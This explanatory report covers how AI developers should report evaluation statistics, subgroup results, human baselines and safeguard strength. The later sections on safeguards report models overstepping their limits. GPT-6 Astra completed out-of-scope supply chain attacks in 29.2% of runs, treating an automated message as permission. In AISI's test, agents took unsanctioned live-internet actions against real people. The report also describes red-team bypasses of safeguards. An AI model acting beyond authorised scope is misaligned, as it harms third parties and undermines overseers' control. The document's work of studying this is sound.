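Suppose a second model scores 87 out of 100. If the two models took separate tests, the standard error of the difference is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 5 points. The second model's lead is then 4 points, plus or minus about 10, so the second model could easily be the weaker of the two.

ISED makes this point by noting that the two models' intervals overlap, but overlap is only a rough guide. With 1,000 questions and the same percentages, the intervals would still overlap slightly, yet the lead would be 4 points, plus or minus about 3, which is hard to attribute to chance. A report should give the interval for the difference itself.

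If both models answered the same 100 questions, the developer can estimate the lead more precisely. Suppose both models got 82 questions right and 12 wrong, and of the remaining six, the second model got five right and the first model got one. The luck of drawing easy or hard questions affects both scores alike, so most of it cancels out. The developer scores each question +1 if only the second model got it right, −1 if only the first did, and 0 otherwise, then calculates the standard error of the mean of these differences. It is 2.4 points, so the lead is 4 points, plus or minus about 5.

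That is half the earlier margin, but the interval still includes zero. Six questions are also very few to rely on, since two equally good models would split them five to one or more unevenly about 22% of the time. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), paired comparison can reveal differences several times smaller on other tests, especially when most of the variation comes from randomness in the models' own answers.

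Outsiders cannot do this calculation from two total scores. They need the result for each question or, failing that, the correlation between the two models' scores, from which they can work out the paired standard error. Miller therefore asks developers to publish the difference, its standard error and interval, and the correlation. He illustrates the format with two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought:

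| Test | Questions | Galleon | Dreadnought | Galleon's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% | 63.0% | +2.5 | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% | 86.7% | −3.1 | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% | 78.0% | −2.7 | −6.1 to +0.7 |

Galleon's lead on MATH is the only one that is clearly more than noise. Counting wins would still favor Dreadnought, which is ahead on the other two tests.

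Developers can also calculate in advance how small a difference a test is likely to detect. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a test needs about 970 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points. With 198 questions, the difference has to be about 13 points for the same chance of detection if the model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if it answers each ten times. If a system card reports that a new model is no more dangerous than the last one, but the test could reliably detect only a jump of 13 points or more, the card should mention that limit.

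### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

Sometimes readers only care about the questions on the test, as when a company wants to know whether an update broke any of 500 routine tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

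The same percentage can estimate both benchmark accuracy, on the test's own questions, and generalized accuracy, on questions like them, but the margins of error differ. If a model gives the same answers every time, one run gives its benchmark accuracy exactly, while the uncertainty in its generalized accuracy still depends on the number of questions. The simple standard error formula suits generalized accuracy but gives a needlessly wide interval for benchmark accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, describes pairs of models whose results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer could truthfully write that one model in such a pair beat the other on the test, but not that it is better at questions of that kind.

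To estimate generalized accuracy more precisely, Keller and colleagues use a generalized linear mixed model, a kind of regression that is common in other fields. In its simplest form, it gives each language model an ability and each question a difficulty:

log(chance of a right answer / chance of a wrong answer) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance for one of difficulty 2. "Mixed" means that the regression treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider range of possible questions, which allows conclusions about questions outside the test.

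Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated accuracies were similar to plain averages, with narrower intervals. The regression showed that chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. On two tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, a set of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about a table of penguins, their results were fairly consistent across attempts at the same question but much better on some questions than on others. On a task about logical fallacies, their results varied more between attempts and less between questions. To get a more precise score, a tester would do best to add questions to the penguin task and attempts to the fallacy task.

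The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, which outsiders can't check without the data for each question. A plain interval, with a note on which accuracy it describes, would probably serve readers of most system cards better.

Neither kind of interval covers everything that could have moved the score. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that standard intervals ignore the wording of the prompt, the temperature and the choice of autograder, and that the problem gets worse with more data. If an awkward prompt lowers a model's score by five points, adding questions narrows the interval around a score that is still five points too low. A developer can rerun part of the test with other prompts and autograders and report how much the score changes. Under a related STREAM criterion, developers report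 results from tests with major changes that bear on safety, such as different tools or safeguards, or state that they ran none.

### The average, the maximum and the best of several tries

McCaslin and colleagues let developers choose which summary statistic to report, but ask them to briefly explain their choice. They expect the average and the maximum to usually be the most useful. The average shows how the model typically performs. The maximum matters because a single dangerous answer could do great harm, and because it may indicate what the model could do reliably with better prompts and tools.

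A maximum score is hard to interpret without the number of runs. In an invented example from STREAM, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation (the typical spread between runs) of 8.2 points, and reaches 68.8% in its best run. If run scores follow a bell curve with that average and spread, the best of five runs will be about 57% and the best of a hundred about 68%. A developer who reports only the maximum could therefore make a model look more or less dangerous by choosing when to stop testing.

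The same example gives a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5% for the average. Variation between the ten runs alone would produce an interval about this wide, so it seems to leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In NIST's terms it is an interval for benchmark accuracy, but readers of a dangerous capability test will almost certainly assume that it also covers the choice of questions. The example would still earn full marks under STREAM.

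Best-of-several scores, such as the 78% from ten tries at each practice server, should be reported beside the single-try score when an attacker could make that many tries and recognise a success. If each failure would take an attacker weeks of laboratory work, the average better reflects the real danger. *Don’t Pass@𝑘* recommends replacing such pass@k scores (*k* is the number of tries) with a Bayesian average and stated uncertainty. On several mathematics competitions, that average produced a stable ranking of models with far fewer samples. This is a good reason not to rank models by pass@k, but a weaker reason to omit the figure from a risk assessment, where readers want to know whether a persistent attacker would eventually succeed.

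### What to disclose about a human baseline

A score of 60% on a virology test means little to most readers until they learn how people did on the same questions. Such a comparison is called a human baseline, and it can mislead as easily as the model's own score. "Above expert level" might refer to professors of virology or to biology graduates who had two minutes per question. STREAM has three criteria for developers that report a baseline:

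| | For half marks | For full marks, also |
|---|---|---|
| People | How many took part and their qualifications; for experts, their field and their education or experience | How the developer recruited them, and anything likely to bias the sample |
| Results | Suitable summary figures, such as the average | The uncertainty, the reason for the choice of figures, and any important differences from the model's test |
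| Conditions | The time allowed and the resources, such as internet access or software | How the developer motivated people, for instance with pay, and how long they spent on a typical question |

Human participants need proper elicitation as much as models do. If they are tired, badly paid or cut off from the reference works they normally use, the human baseline will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. In a press release about the model's abilities, the same mistake would make the model look better than it is.

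In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, 15 experts with doctorates have eight hours and can use the internet but no AI assistants. They earn $200 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $200 for high scores. Their average score is 62%, with an interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Readers could not tell from the average alone that the interval is about 20 points wide. McCaslin and colleagues also disclose that 13 of the 15 experts are based in the United States and that the microbiologists did better on questions in their own field.

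Some baselines are too expensive, legally difficult or uninformative, for instance when older models already do far better than experts. In these cases, the developer should explain why it has no baseline and offer another point of comparison. A panel of specialists could agree on which scores would worry them, preferably before seeing the model's scores. A smaller developer could show that its model scores below a stronger one already on the market. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such comparisons can allow the absolute level of danger to rise, because each new model looks acceptable beside the last.

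### How to word an inconclusive result

An experiment that measures how much a model helps people is a better guide to danger than any baseline. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment of this kind so far in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus leading language models without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main preregistered question was how many would complete three tasks that together model the making of a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

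Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter, more than doubling it, or anything in between. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

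Hong and colleagues then ran an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with language models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of 22 steps. On the cell task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The difference on this task was statistically significant among participants who attended nearly every session, but this is one comparison among many and excludes those who gave up.

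From these results one writer could report that AI does not help novices, and another that it makes them 40% more successful. Both would be wrong. Even the paper's abstract concludes that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures", which is firmer than an upper limit of 2.62 allows. The discussion section is more careful and notes that the low completion rates limit what the main result can show. A developer that ran such a trial could write:

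> Four of 77 people with language models (5.2%) and five of 76 without (6.6%) completed the sequence, a ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). Too few people finished for us to judge whether the models help. We had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An analysis we did not plan in advance suggests that success on a typical task is 1.4 times as likely with the models (0.74 to 2.62), which is also compatible with no effect. Participants used models from mid-2025 after four hours of training, so these figures are not an estimate of the worst case.

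If about 6.6% of people succeed without help, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of their odds of success. Earlier hands-on laboratory studies were short or had at most ten participants.

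## Which subgroup results should be shown?

A score with a narrow margin of error can still be an average of very different results. Suppose a developer sends its model 1,000 harmful requests, 900 in English and 100 in another language. The model gives harmful answers to 18 of the English requests (2%) and 15 of the others (15%). The overall rate is 3.3%, with a 95% interval from 2.4% to 4.6%. Readers who see only the overall rate can't tell that the rate in the second language is 15%. That 15% is uncertain, with an interval from about 9% to 23%, but even the low end is about three times the top of the English interval (3.1%).

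The total also depends on the mix of requests, which the developer chose. With 500 requests in each language and the same two rates, the total would be 8.5%.

### The case for splitting results

Mitchell and colleagues supported their model card proposal with examples from outside computing. Crash-test dummies with typically female proportions came into use only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in real side impacts. Some drugs tested only on men led to overdoses in women. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration began to require trial results broken down by categories such as age, race and gender.

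Splitting results by one characteristic at a time can still miss a problem. In 1976, Emma DeGraffenreid and others sued General Motors for discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against them because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for factory work were men. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also ask for results on combinations of characteristics, such as age and gender.

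In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) use the term "disaggregated evaluation" for measuring and reporting performance separately for different groups of people. They write that the idea is simple but the design involves many choices, some of which affect the results. They want developers to document those choices. Under the model card proposal, a developer lists the factors likely to affect performance and the factors it tested, and explains any difference between the two lists. This takes almost no work and shows readers which groups the developer hasn't tested.

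### Language and dialect

The language of a request can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), the open model Olmo complied with 0% of the harmful prompts in one standard set and 13.7% after they were translated. Another open model, Llama, was most vulnerable in English, so readers can't assume that English results are the best case.

The filters used with a model can have the same weakness. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes an open classifier that checks a model's answers for harmful content. Its developers tested it on the same 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages. It missed 4.6% of the harmful answers in English and 22.2% in Hindi. Because the conversations were the same, harder topics in Hindi can't explain the gap.

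A model may give a harmless answer in another language only because it handles that language poorly. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that harmless answers included real refusals, excuses about language difficulties and unusable text. A simple count of harmless answers includes all three, so a later model with better Hindi could look more dangerous even though its refusals had not changed. A report should therefore count refusals and failures separately. The same paper also shows why a developer should split results by stage. Across ten models, harmful requests in languages other than English raised the average rate at which models agreed to use a web retrieval tool from 46.9% to 67.4%, but translating only the retrieved pages had no consistent effect on harm.

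The autograder may also be less accurate in some languages. In a joint test of two models in ten languages, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) measured how often human annotators disagreed with the autograder. A developer should report this disagreement rate for each language, because otherwise readers can't tell a flaw in the model from a flaw in the autograder.

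The report should also state whether native speakers wrote the prompts or software translated them, since translated prompts can miss local dangers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this research, cites test prompts from several languages that separate harms specific to one place from harms found everywhere. The report should name the dialect too, since a result for "Arabic" could refer to the formal written language or to the everyday Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic that many people type.

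System cards often leave out subgroup results. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports a test of harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model gave a harmless answer 96.34% of the time (± 0.16 points) without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product adds to each conversation). The table combines all seven languages into this one figure. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts and the failure rate was 2% in six languages, it would be nearly 14% in the seventh. Nothing suggests that this happened, but separate results for each language would have let readers check. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran a harder version of the test in English only.

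*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for reporting evaluations that includes a list of the languages tested, because a claim that a model supports many languages does not show which ones the developer tested. The paper includes completed cards for existing models, and the card for Qwen3-4B-Base lists 63 languages but no safety evaluation.

### People in the prompt and people at the keyboard

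A model may treat people differently depending on how a prompt describes them. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests this with short stories about people who differ in age, race, gender, disability or income. In one example from the Opus 5 card, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the question is who was forgetful. The right answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some names, which makes "the 22-year-old" the right answer.

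Opus 5 answered 100% of the ambiguous questions correctly and 81.6% of those with enough information. Anthropic also gives a bias score, which is positive if the errors lean towards stereotypes and negative if they lean away from them. It was 0.02% on the ambiguous questions and −2.00% on the others. The negative score means the model was slightly more likely to answer "cannot be determined" when the correct answer matched a stereotype. For instance, it gave that answer when asked who neglected their children's education in a story where a family on welfare skipped a parent-teacher meeting and a well-off family attended.

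The card reports these scores only for all attributes combined. A model that leaned ten points towards stereotypes about age and ten points away from stereotypes about race could have an overall score near zero. The tables also omit margins of error, though Anthropic notes that it ignored them when highlighting the best scores.

Age also matters, because some answers that suit an adult are unsafe for a 14-year-old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate results for users under 18 in six categories: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, gore, self-harm, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six. But OpenAI ran the tests with its protections for minors switched on, and these apply when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18, so the results don't cover teenagers the system mistakes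 for adults. Readers would also need to know how often it makes that mistake.

Anthropic's child safety tests cover a different danger, mainly requests that could help someone abuse children. Its consumer service is for adults only, though companies that build on its models may serve minors if they add safeguards.

### Tools that protect children

Subgroup results matter just as much for the tools that online platforms use to find images of child sexual abuse. These tools come without model cards. François and colleagues describe two designs. One is trained on confirmed abuse images. The other combines a nudity detector with an age estimator, which avoids training on illegal material but can miss images where the child's face isn't visible.

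François and colleagues suggest that vendors report error rates separately for photographs and AI-generated images, and by skin tone, gender, age and region. For example, if a tool's age estimator tended to overestimate the age of girls with darker skin, the tool would miss more images of them, but its overall accuracy might barely change. A platform that knew this could send more of those images to human reviewers. For tools that detect grooming (building a child's trust in order to abuse them), the languages and slang in the training data matter most.

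Vendors have little commercial reason to publish these figures. Fewer than five commercial classifiers detect previously unidentified abuse images, so buyers have few alternatives. Outside researchers can't easily test the classifiers, because possessing the images is illegal in most cases.

### Type of harm and length of conversation

A total gives the same weight to a calorie target for someone with an eating disorder as to instructions for a bomb. Developers should therefore report each type of harm separately, and separate the more severe failures from the less severe ones. OpenAI breaks down results by type of harm in a test of Astra on simulated office tasks. When Astra had no instructions about when to ask for approval, 3.4% of the outcomes were misaligned (unintended and potentially harmful). The rate was 6.8% for unauthorised transactions and 0.0% for destructive actions. A company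 that wants to let the model make purchases would learn more from the 6.8% than from the total.

The length of a conversation can matter even more. In long tests, Anthropic has a second model play a user who gradually steers the conversation towards harm. The results for Opus 5 without a system prompt were:

| | Single harmful or risky request: harmless answers | Long conversation: appropriate throughout |
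|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 100% | 86% (± 4) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.28% (± 0.20) | 69% (± 9) |
| Election integrity | 100% | 91% (± 4) |

Someone who read only the first column would conclude that the model hardly ever fails. The long tests also have more determined users and different marking rules, so length alone doesn't explain the gap. The marking rules also differ between areas, so Anthropic warns against comparing areas. On claude.ai, with its system prompt, the model handled 90% (± 9) of the long conversations about self-harm appropriately, compared with 69% without the prompt. A business that uses the model without that prompt needs the lower figure.

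A report must also state what it counts. Anthropic counts conversations that were appropriate throughout, while OpenAI's long mental health tests count individual messages that follow its policies. If 98% of a model's messages are safe and failures are independent, about 67% of conversations with 20 such messages will be free of failures (0.98²⁰).

### Small groups and false alarms

Splitting results into subgroups leaves fewer prompts in each group. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Llama model gave unsafe answers to 24% of one set of prompts in Yoruba and to none in English. The set had 25 prompts, so 24% is six answers, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 43%. A classifier labelled the six answers unsafe, and no Yoruba speaker has checked them. The result justifies testing Yoruba properly, but it is a poor estimate of how often the model gives unsafe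 answers.

Reporting results for combinations of groups takes even more prompts. Measuring a failure rate of around 5% to within three points takes about 200 prompts, so the 112 combinations of seven languages and 16 policy areas in the Opus 5 test would need about 22,400. Generating that many should be manageable, because Anthropic used 140,000 machine-generated prompts in its harder English test of Opus 4.6. Finding native speakers to check the prompts and answers is probably harder.

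*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) offers a partial remedy when more data is not available. Its method estimates the groups' results together in one regression instead of calculating each separately, and can give reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 observations. As with NIST's regression for whole tests, outsiders would need the underlying data to check the method's assumptions.

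More splits also produce more false alarms. A test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference one time in 20 when none exists. With 20 independent splits and no true differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A developer could bring that chance down to about 5% by using a stricter level of 0.25% for each split. But the developer would then miss more real problems in small groups, which may be worse than false alarms in safety testing.

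It is better to choose the splits before seeing the results and label any later ones as exploratory. The report should then give the number of prompts in every group and show the worst group with its interval. In the example with two languages, the developer could write:

> The model gave harmful answers to 33 of 1,000 requests (3.3%). The rate was 2% in English (18 of 900; 95% interval 1.3% to 3.1%) and 15% in [second language] (15 of 100; 9% to 23%). We chose this split before testing, and two native speakers confirmed all 15 harmful answers.

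The worst-scoring of many groups will usually look worse than it is. If 20 groups of 100 prompts all have a true failure rate of 5%, the highest measured rate will typically be about 9% by luck. Testing that group again with new prompts would show whether the problem is real.

### What published reports leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models, the latest from the third quarter of 2025. It scored only how much developers reported in seven areas, including bias and unequal performance across groups, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result). On bias, Google averaged 2.0, OpenAI 1.47, Anthropic 1.22 and Mistral 0.27. On unequal performance, Google averaged 1.33, OpenAI 1.18 and Anthropic 0.67.

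Developers' reports averaged 0.77 across all areas, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. The comparison is biased in favor of outside evaluations because the researchers found them by searching for each topic, so papers without such tests rarely entered the sample.

Reuel and colleagues also conclude that reporting on bias has declined. The average for new models fell from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third. Different developers release models each quarter, so changes within one company are better evidence. Meta reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. One of the ten developers' representatives the researchers interviewed said that, "given the current political climate", bias was "something we downplay".

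### Objections to splitting by group

Many tests of language models can compare results by characteristics such as race or gender without using sensitive information about real people. BBQ uses invented people, and one of the two original model cards tested a comment filter on artificial sentences that differed only in identity terms. The first version of the filter did badly on sentences with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did better. For tests that do use sensitive information, Mitchell and colleagues recommend working with privacy experts to decide which characteristics a developer may responsibly infer.

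Readers may dispute the categories. The model card for the smile detector divided results into male and not male, based on annotators' impressions of celebrities' faces. Mitchell and colleagues admitted in the card that this was too crude. They advise using people's own descriptions of themselves where possible, and otherwise stating clearly that the labels are someone else's perception, so that readers who reject the categories can discount the result.

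In the United States, fairness testing is also a political issue. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed a revised framework among its upcoming work. Developers could still publish subgroup results after such a change, though they might be more reluctant to. The plan does support some bias testing, since it recommends research on whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 includes a test of political even-handedness, with 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing sides.

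## How should safeguards and their effects be reported?

The safeguards active during a test can greatly change its result. In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported how a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra had performed on a security task in a simulated environment. The model completed a supply chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) outside the scope of the task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, OpenAI's filters for blocking such activity.

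Without that last detail, readers would take 29.2% as the rate for the product that customers use. It is the rate for the model with its main protection removed. It also can't show how well the classifiers work, because that would take a second set of runs with them on. The instructions were part of the test conditions too. Astra frequently requested permission before an attack. An automatic message then left the decision to the model's own judgement, and the model sometimes treated this as approval. Even after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment, the model occasionally completed such attacks. The number therefore needs its condition in the same sentence:

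> With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack in 29.2% of simulated runs.

### Why one score is not enough

A single score cannot show both what a model can do and what users can get from it, because safeguards are meant to block some of what the model can do. A model tested with safeguards may give few dangerous answers because it lacks the knowledge or because it refused. If the model gives many dangerous answers when tested without safeguards, readers still don't know what a customer could get from it.

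Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, therefore ask developers to publish both results. They use "pre-mitigation" for a model that refuses nothing and is otherwise at least about as capable as the released one. Developers may have to build this "helpful-only" version for the test, because they often train a model to refuse and to be useful at the same time, rather than adding the refusals afterwards.

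The result without safeguards approximates the worst case. An attacker might trick the model into complying, retrain it through a fine-tuning service or steal its weights. The result with safeguards helps to show whether the developer can safely offer the model through a service it controls. But it gives only a lower limit on the possible harm, because testers never find every way round a safeguard. Bowen and colleagues draw different conclusions from each combination of results:

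| | Model reliably refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Low risk, probably even with public weights | Release may be safe, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| Dangerous ability found | Controlled access may be safe if the developer protects the weights and restricts fine-tuning | The developer needs stronger safeguards before any release |

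They tried the method on four models from 2024, using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions to estimate ability and 39 open-ended questions to measure compliance with dangerous requests. GPT-4o and o1 scored between 70% and 75% for ability, so the ability scores alone would have made them look equally risky. But GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10% to 15%. The test can separate GPT-4o from the other three models but has too few questions to rank those three, since five harmful answers out of 39 give a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 27%.

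Companies generally keep model versions without safeguards private, so outsiders can't compare results with and without safeguards themselves. Bowen and colleagues had to estimate the models' ability from the released versions, which almost never refused the multiple-choice questions.

Bowen and colleagues argue that refusal tests are still useful after a developer has shown that a model lacks dangerous abilities, because the results indicate whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable model. This seems a good reason to run the tests, but a weaker reason to demand them from the developer of a small, harmless model.

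Another objection is that a helpful-only version is a security risk. Bowen and colleagues think that strict access controls can deal with this, but tests of agents can also do harm while they run. In 10 of the 122 runs in AISI's 2026 cyber test, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Of the 19 actions AISI catalogued, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. A developer that tests without safeguards should also report how it contained the test.

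### The version, the safeguards and the refusals

Under STREAM, a developer must name the exact version it tested and state whether this was the version it released and whether the full set of safeguards was in place. To earn full marks, a developer that tested only an earlier or altered version must also estimate how that version's ability differs from the released model's. A short description is enough, such as how much more training the released model had.

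For each test, McCaslin and colleagues also want a list of the active safeguards and a statement of whether the testers tried to bypass them. Full marks require an account of how hard they tried, or a reason for not trying, such as that the model refused no questions. In an invented example for this criterion, a red team spends 240 hours over six weeks developing ways to bypass the safeguards, then another 12 hours on one test because the model refused so many of that test's questions.

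If refusals affected the result, the developer should disclose how many there were, so that readers can tell how far the score might understate the model's ability. Suppose a model answers 60 of 150 questions correctly, refuses 45 and gets the other 45 wrong. Its score is 40%, but its true level could be anywhere from 40%, if it knew none of the answers it withheld, to 70%, if it knew all of them.

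The count is useful even for a version that supposedly has no safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of its models without defining the term, and that models Meta described as "without guardrails" still refused some requests.

Removing safeguards can also lower a score. McCaslin and colleagues point out that in OpenAI's system card for o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. They suggest that training a model to stop refusing may damage its other abilities. Chance could also explain a small gap. Either way, a developer that tested only the version without safeguards would have underestimated the model while believing it had measured the worst case. When the version with safeguards scores higher, the report should treat that score as the better guide to ability.

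### A sample table with four conditions

In the intrusion example, the model scored 18% with refusal training and 62% without it. But the developer had also improved the elicitation between the two runs, so readers can't attribute the whole difference to refusal training. To make the comparison fair, the developer repeats the test with the improved elicitation in every condition. The developer's full system combines refusal training with a filter that screens both requests and answers.

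| Condition | Practice servers broken into (of 200) | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 124 (62%; 95% interval 55% to 68%) | A judgement about the model's ability, and about what a thief who stole the weights could do with it |
| Refusal training only | 44 (22%; 17% to 28%) | An estimate of what users get if the filter is missing or fails |
| Full deployed system | 6 (3%; 1% to 6%) | An estimate of what users get if they ask plainly |
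| Full system under expert attack | 104 (52%) for the most successful of four testers, with 40 hours each | A lower limit on what a skilled, patient attacker could get |

The developer should compare the 62% with its 70% cutoff, because the capability threshold is about what the model can do. The 3% would be the most flattering figure to publicize, but it describes people who give up when the system refuses, which a criminal probably wouldn't do.

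The drop from 44 servers to 6 measures what the filter adds on plain requests after refusal training has already stopped some of them. It doesn't measure how well the filter would work alone. An attacker who gets past the refusal training will also send the filter different requests from those in the test.

In the last condition, one tester found a general bypass after 31 hours and the other three found none. With the bypass, the model was almost as capable as it was without safeguards, so the safeguards mainly delayed the attacker. The table gives no interval for the 52% because all 104 successes depend on that one bypass. The four testers are a more useful sample, and one success in four gives a 95% interval from 5% to 70% for the share of similar experts who would find a bypass in 40 hours.

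A developer may need more than one "full deployed system" row. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by GovAI, recommends separate results for each major way a developer offers a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards, would each need a row.

### How to report strength without publishing a way round

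A developer can report how hard its safeguards were to beat without revealing how to beat them. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out a five-step process. The developer first states what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers it considers and what it assumes about them. Second, it lists the safeguards, including those that limit who can use the system and those that keep the protection effective over time. Third, it gathers evidence, some of which outsiders collect or check. Fourth, it plans regular reassessments. Finally, it argues that the safeguards meet the requirements. AISI sees value in publishing that argument, with redactions if necessary.

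The first step is easy to skip, but without it readers can't tell whether a safeguard that was bypassed after 31 hours succeeded or failed, because that delay might stop a bored teenager but would hardly slow a criminal group.

Reports should state how long testers took to bypass a safeguard, because a ratio alone can make an improvement sound larger than it is. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, describes a roughly 40-fold increase between model generations in the time the institute's testers needed to find a general bypass. The time rose from minutes to several hours, and the testers could still bypass every system they tested.

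Readers also need to know who the testers were and what help they had. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends giving testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might invest. If a report doesn't mention these advantages, readers will underestimate how long an attacker without them would need to get past the safeguards. The paper also recommends keeping testers separate from the people who build the safeguards, who may share the same blind spots.

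A success rate is not very informative unless the report also gives the time testers spent. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each tester tries to get the system to fulfil them. The developer then plots a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent for each tester. It adjusts the curves for protections it assessed separately, such as account bans, and extrapolates a trend from them.

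The shape of the curve matters because some bypasses work for every request and others for only one. Suppose a tester has 40 harmful requests. Against system A, the tester needs 30 hours to find a general bypass and then 10 minutes for each further request, so all 40 take 36.5 hours. Against system B, every request needs its own bypass and takes 1.5 hours, so all 40 take 60 hours. Measured by time to first success, A is 20 times as strong as B, but someone who needs answers to all 40 requests would get them sooner from A. Publishing the two curves would show this difference without helping anyone repeat the attack.

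The developer should grade what the testers obtained, since a vague hint and a complete plan would otherwise each count as one harmful answer. If it repaired a weakness, it should give the date and the result of a new test. Repeating only the old bypass would show that one gap is closed, so some testers should look for new gaps. The results of even a good retest go out of date. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates general bypasses against the best-defended systems, so earlier estimates based on human effort may have become too reassuring.

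For the system in the table, the developer could write:

> We gave four outside testers 40 hours each. All had at least three years' experience of attacking language models, knew how our filter worked, and were exempt from account bans. One found a general bypass after 31 hours. With it, the model broke into 104 of 200 practice servers, gaining full control of 61 and access to some files on 43. We changed the filter on 3 August. The same tester and two new ones then spent 40 hours each and found no bypass. We have given the details of the original bypass to [named institute].

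A paragraph like this about Claude Fable would have given officials more information. In 2026 they feared that users could get round its safeguards, and the concerns reached them through informal channels, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A system that refused everything would never give a harmful answer, so the GovAI report recommends that developers publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests, alongside their performance on harmful ones. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, harmless requests come from people such as a school pupil who wants to understand gene editing and a graduate student whose DNA-copying experiment keeps failing. Methods for making vaccines can also help someone make a dangerous virus, so a filter can't simply block the subject.

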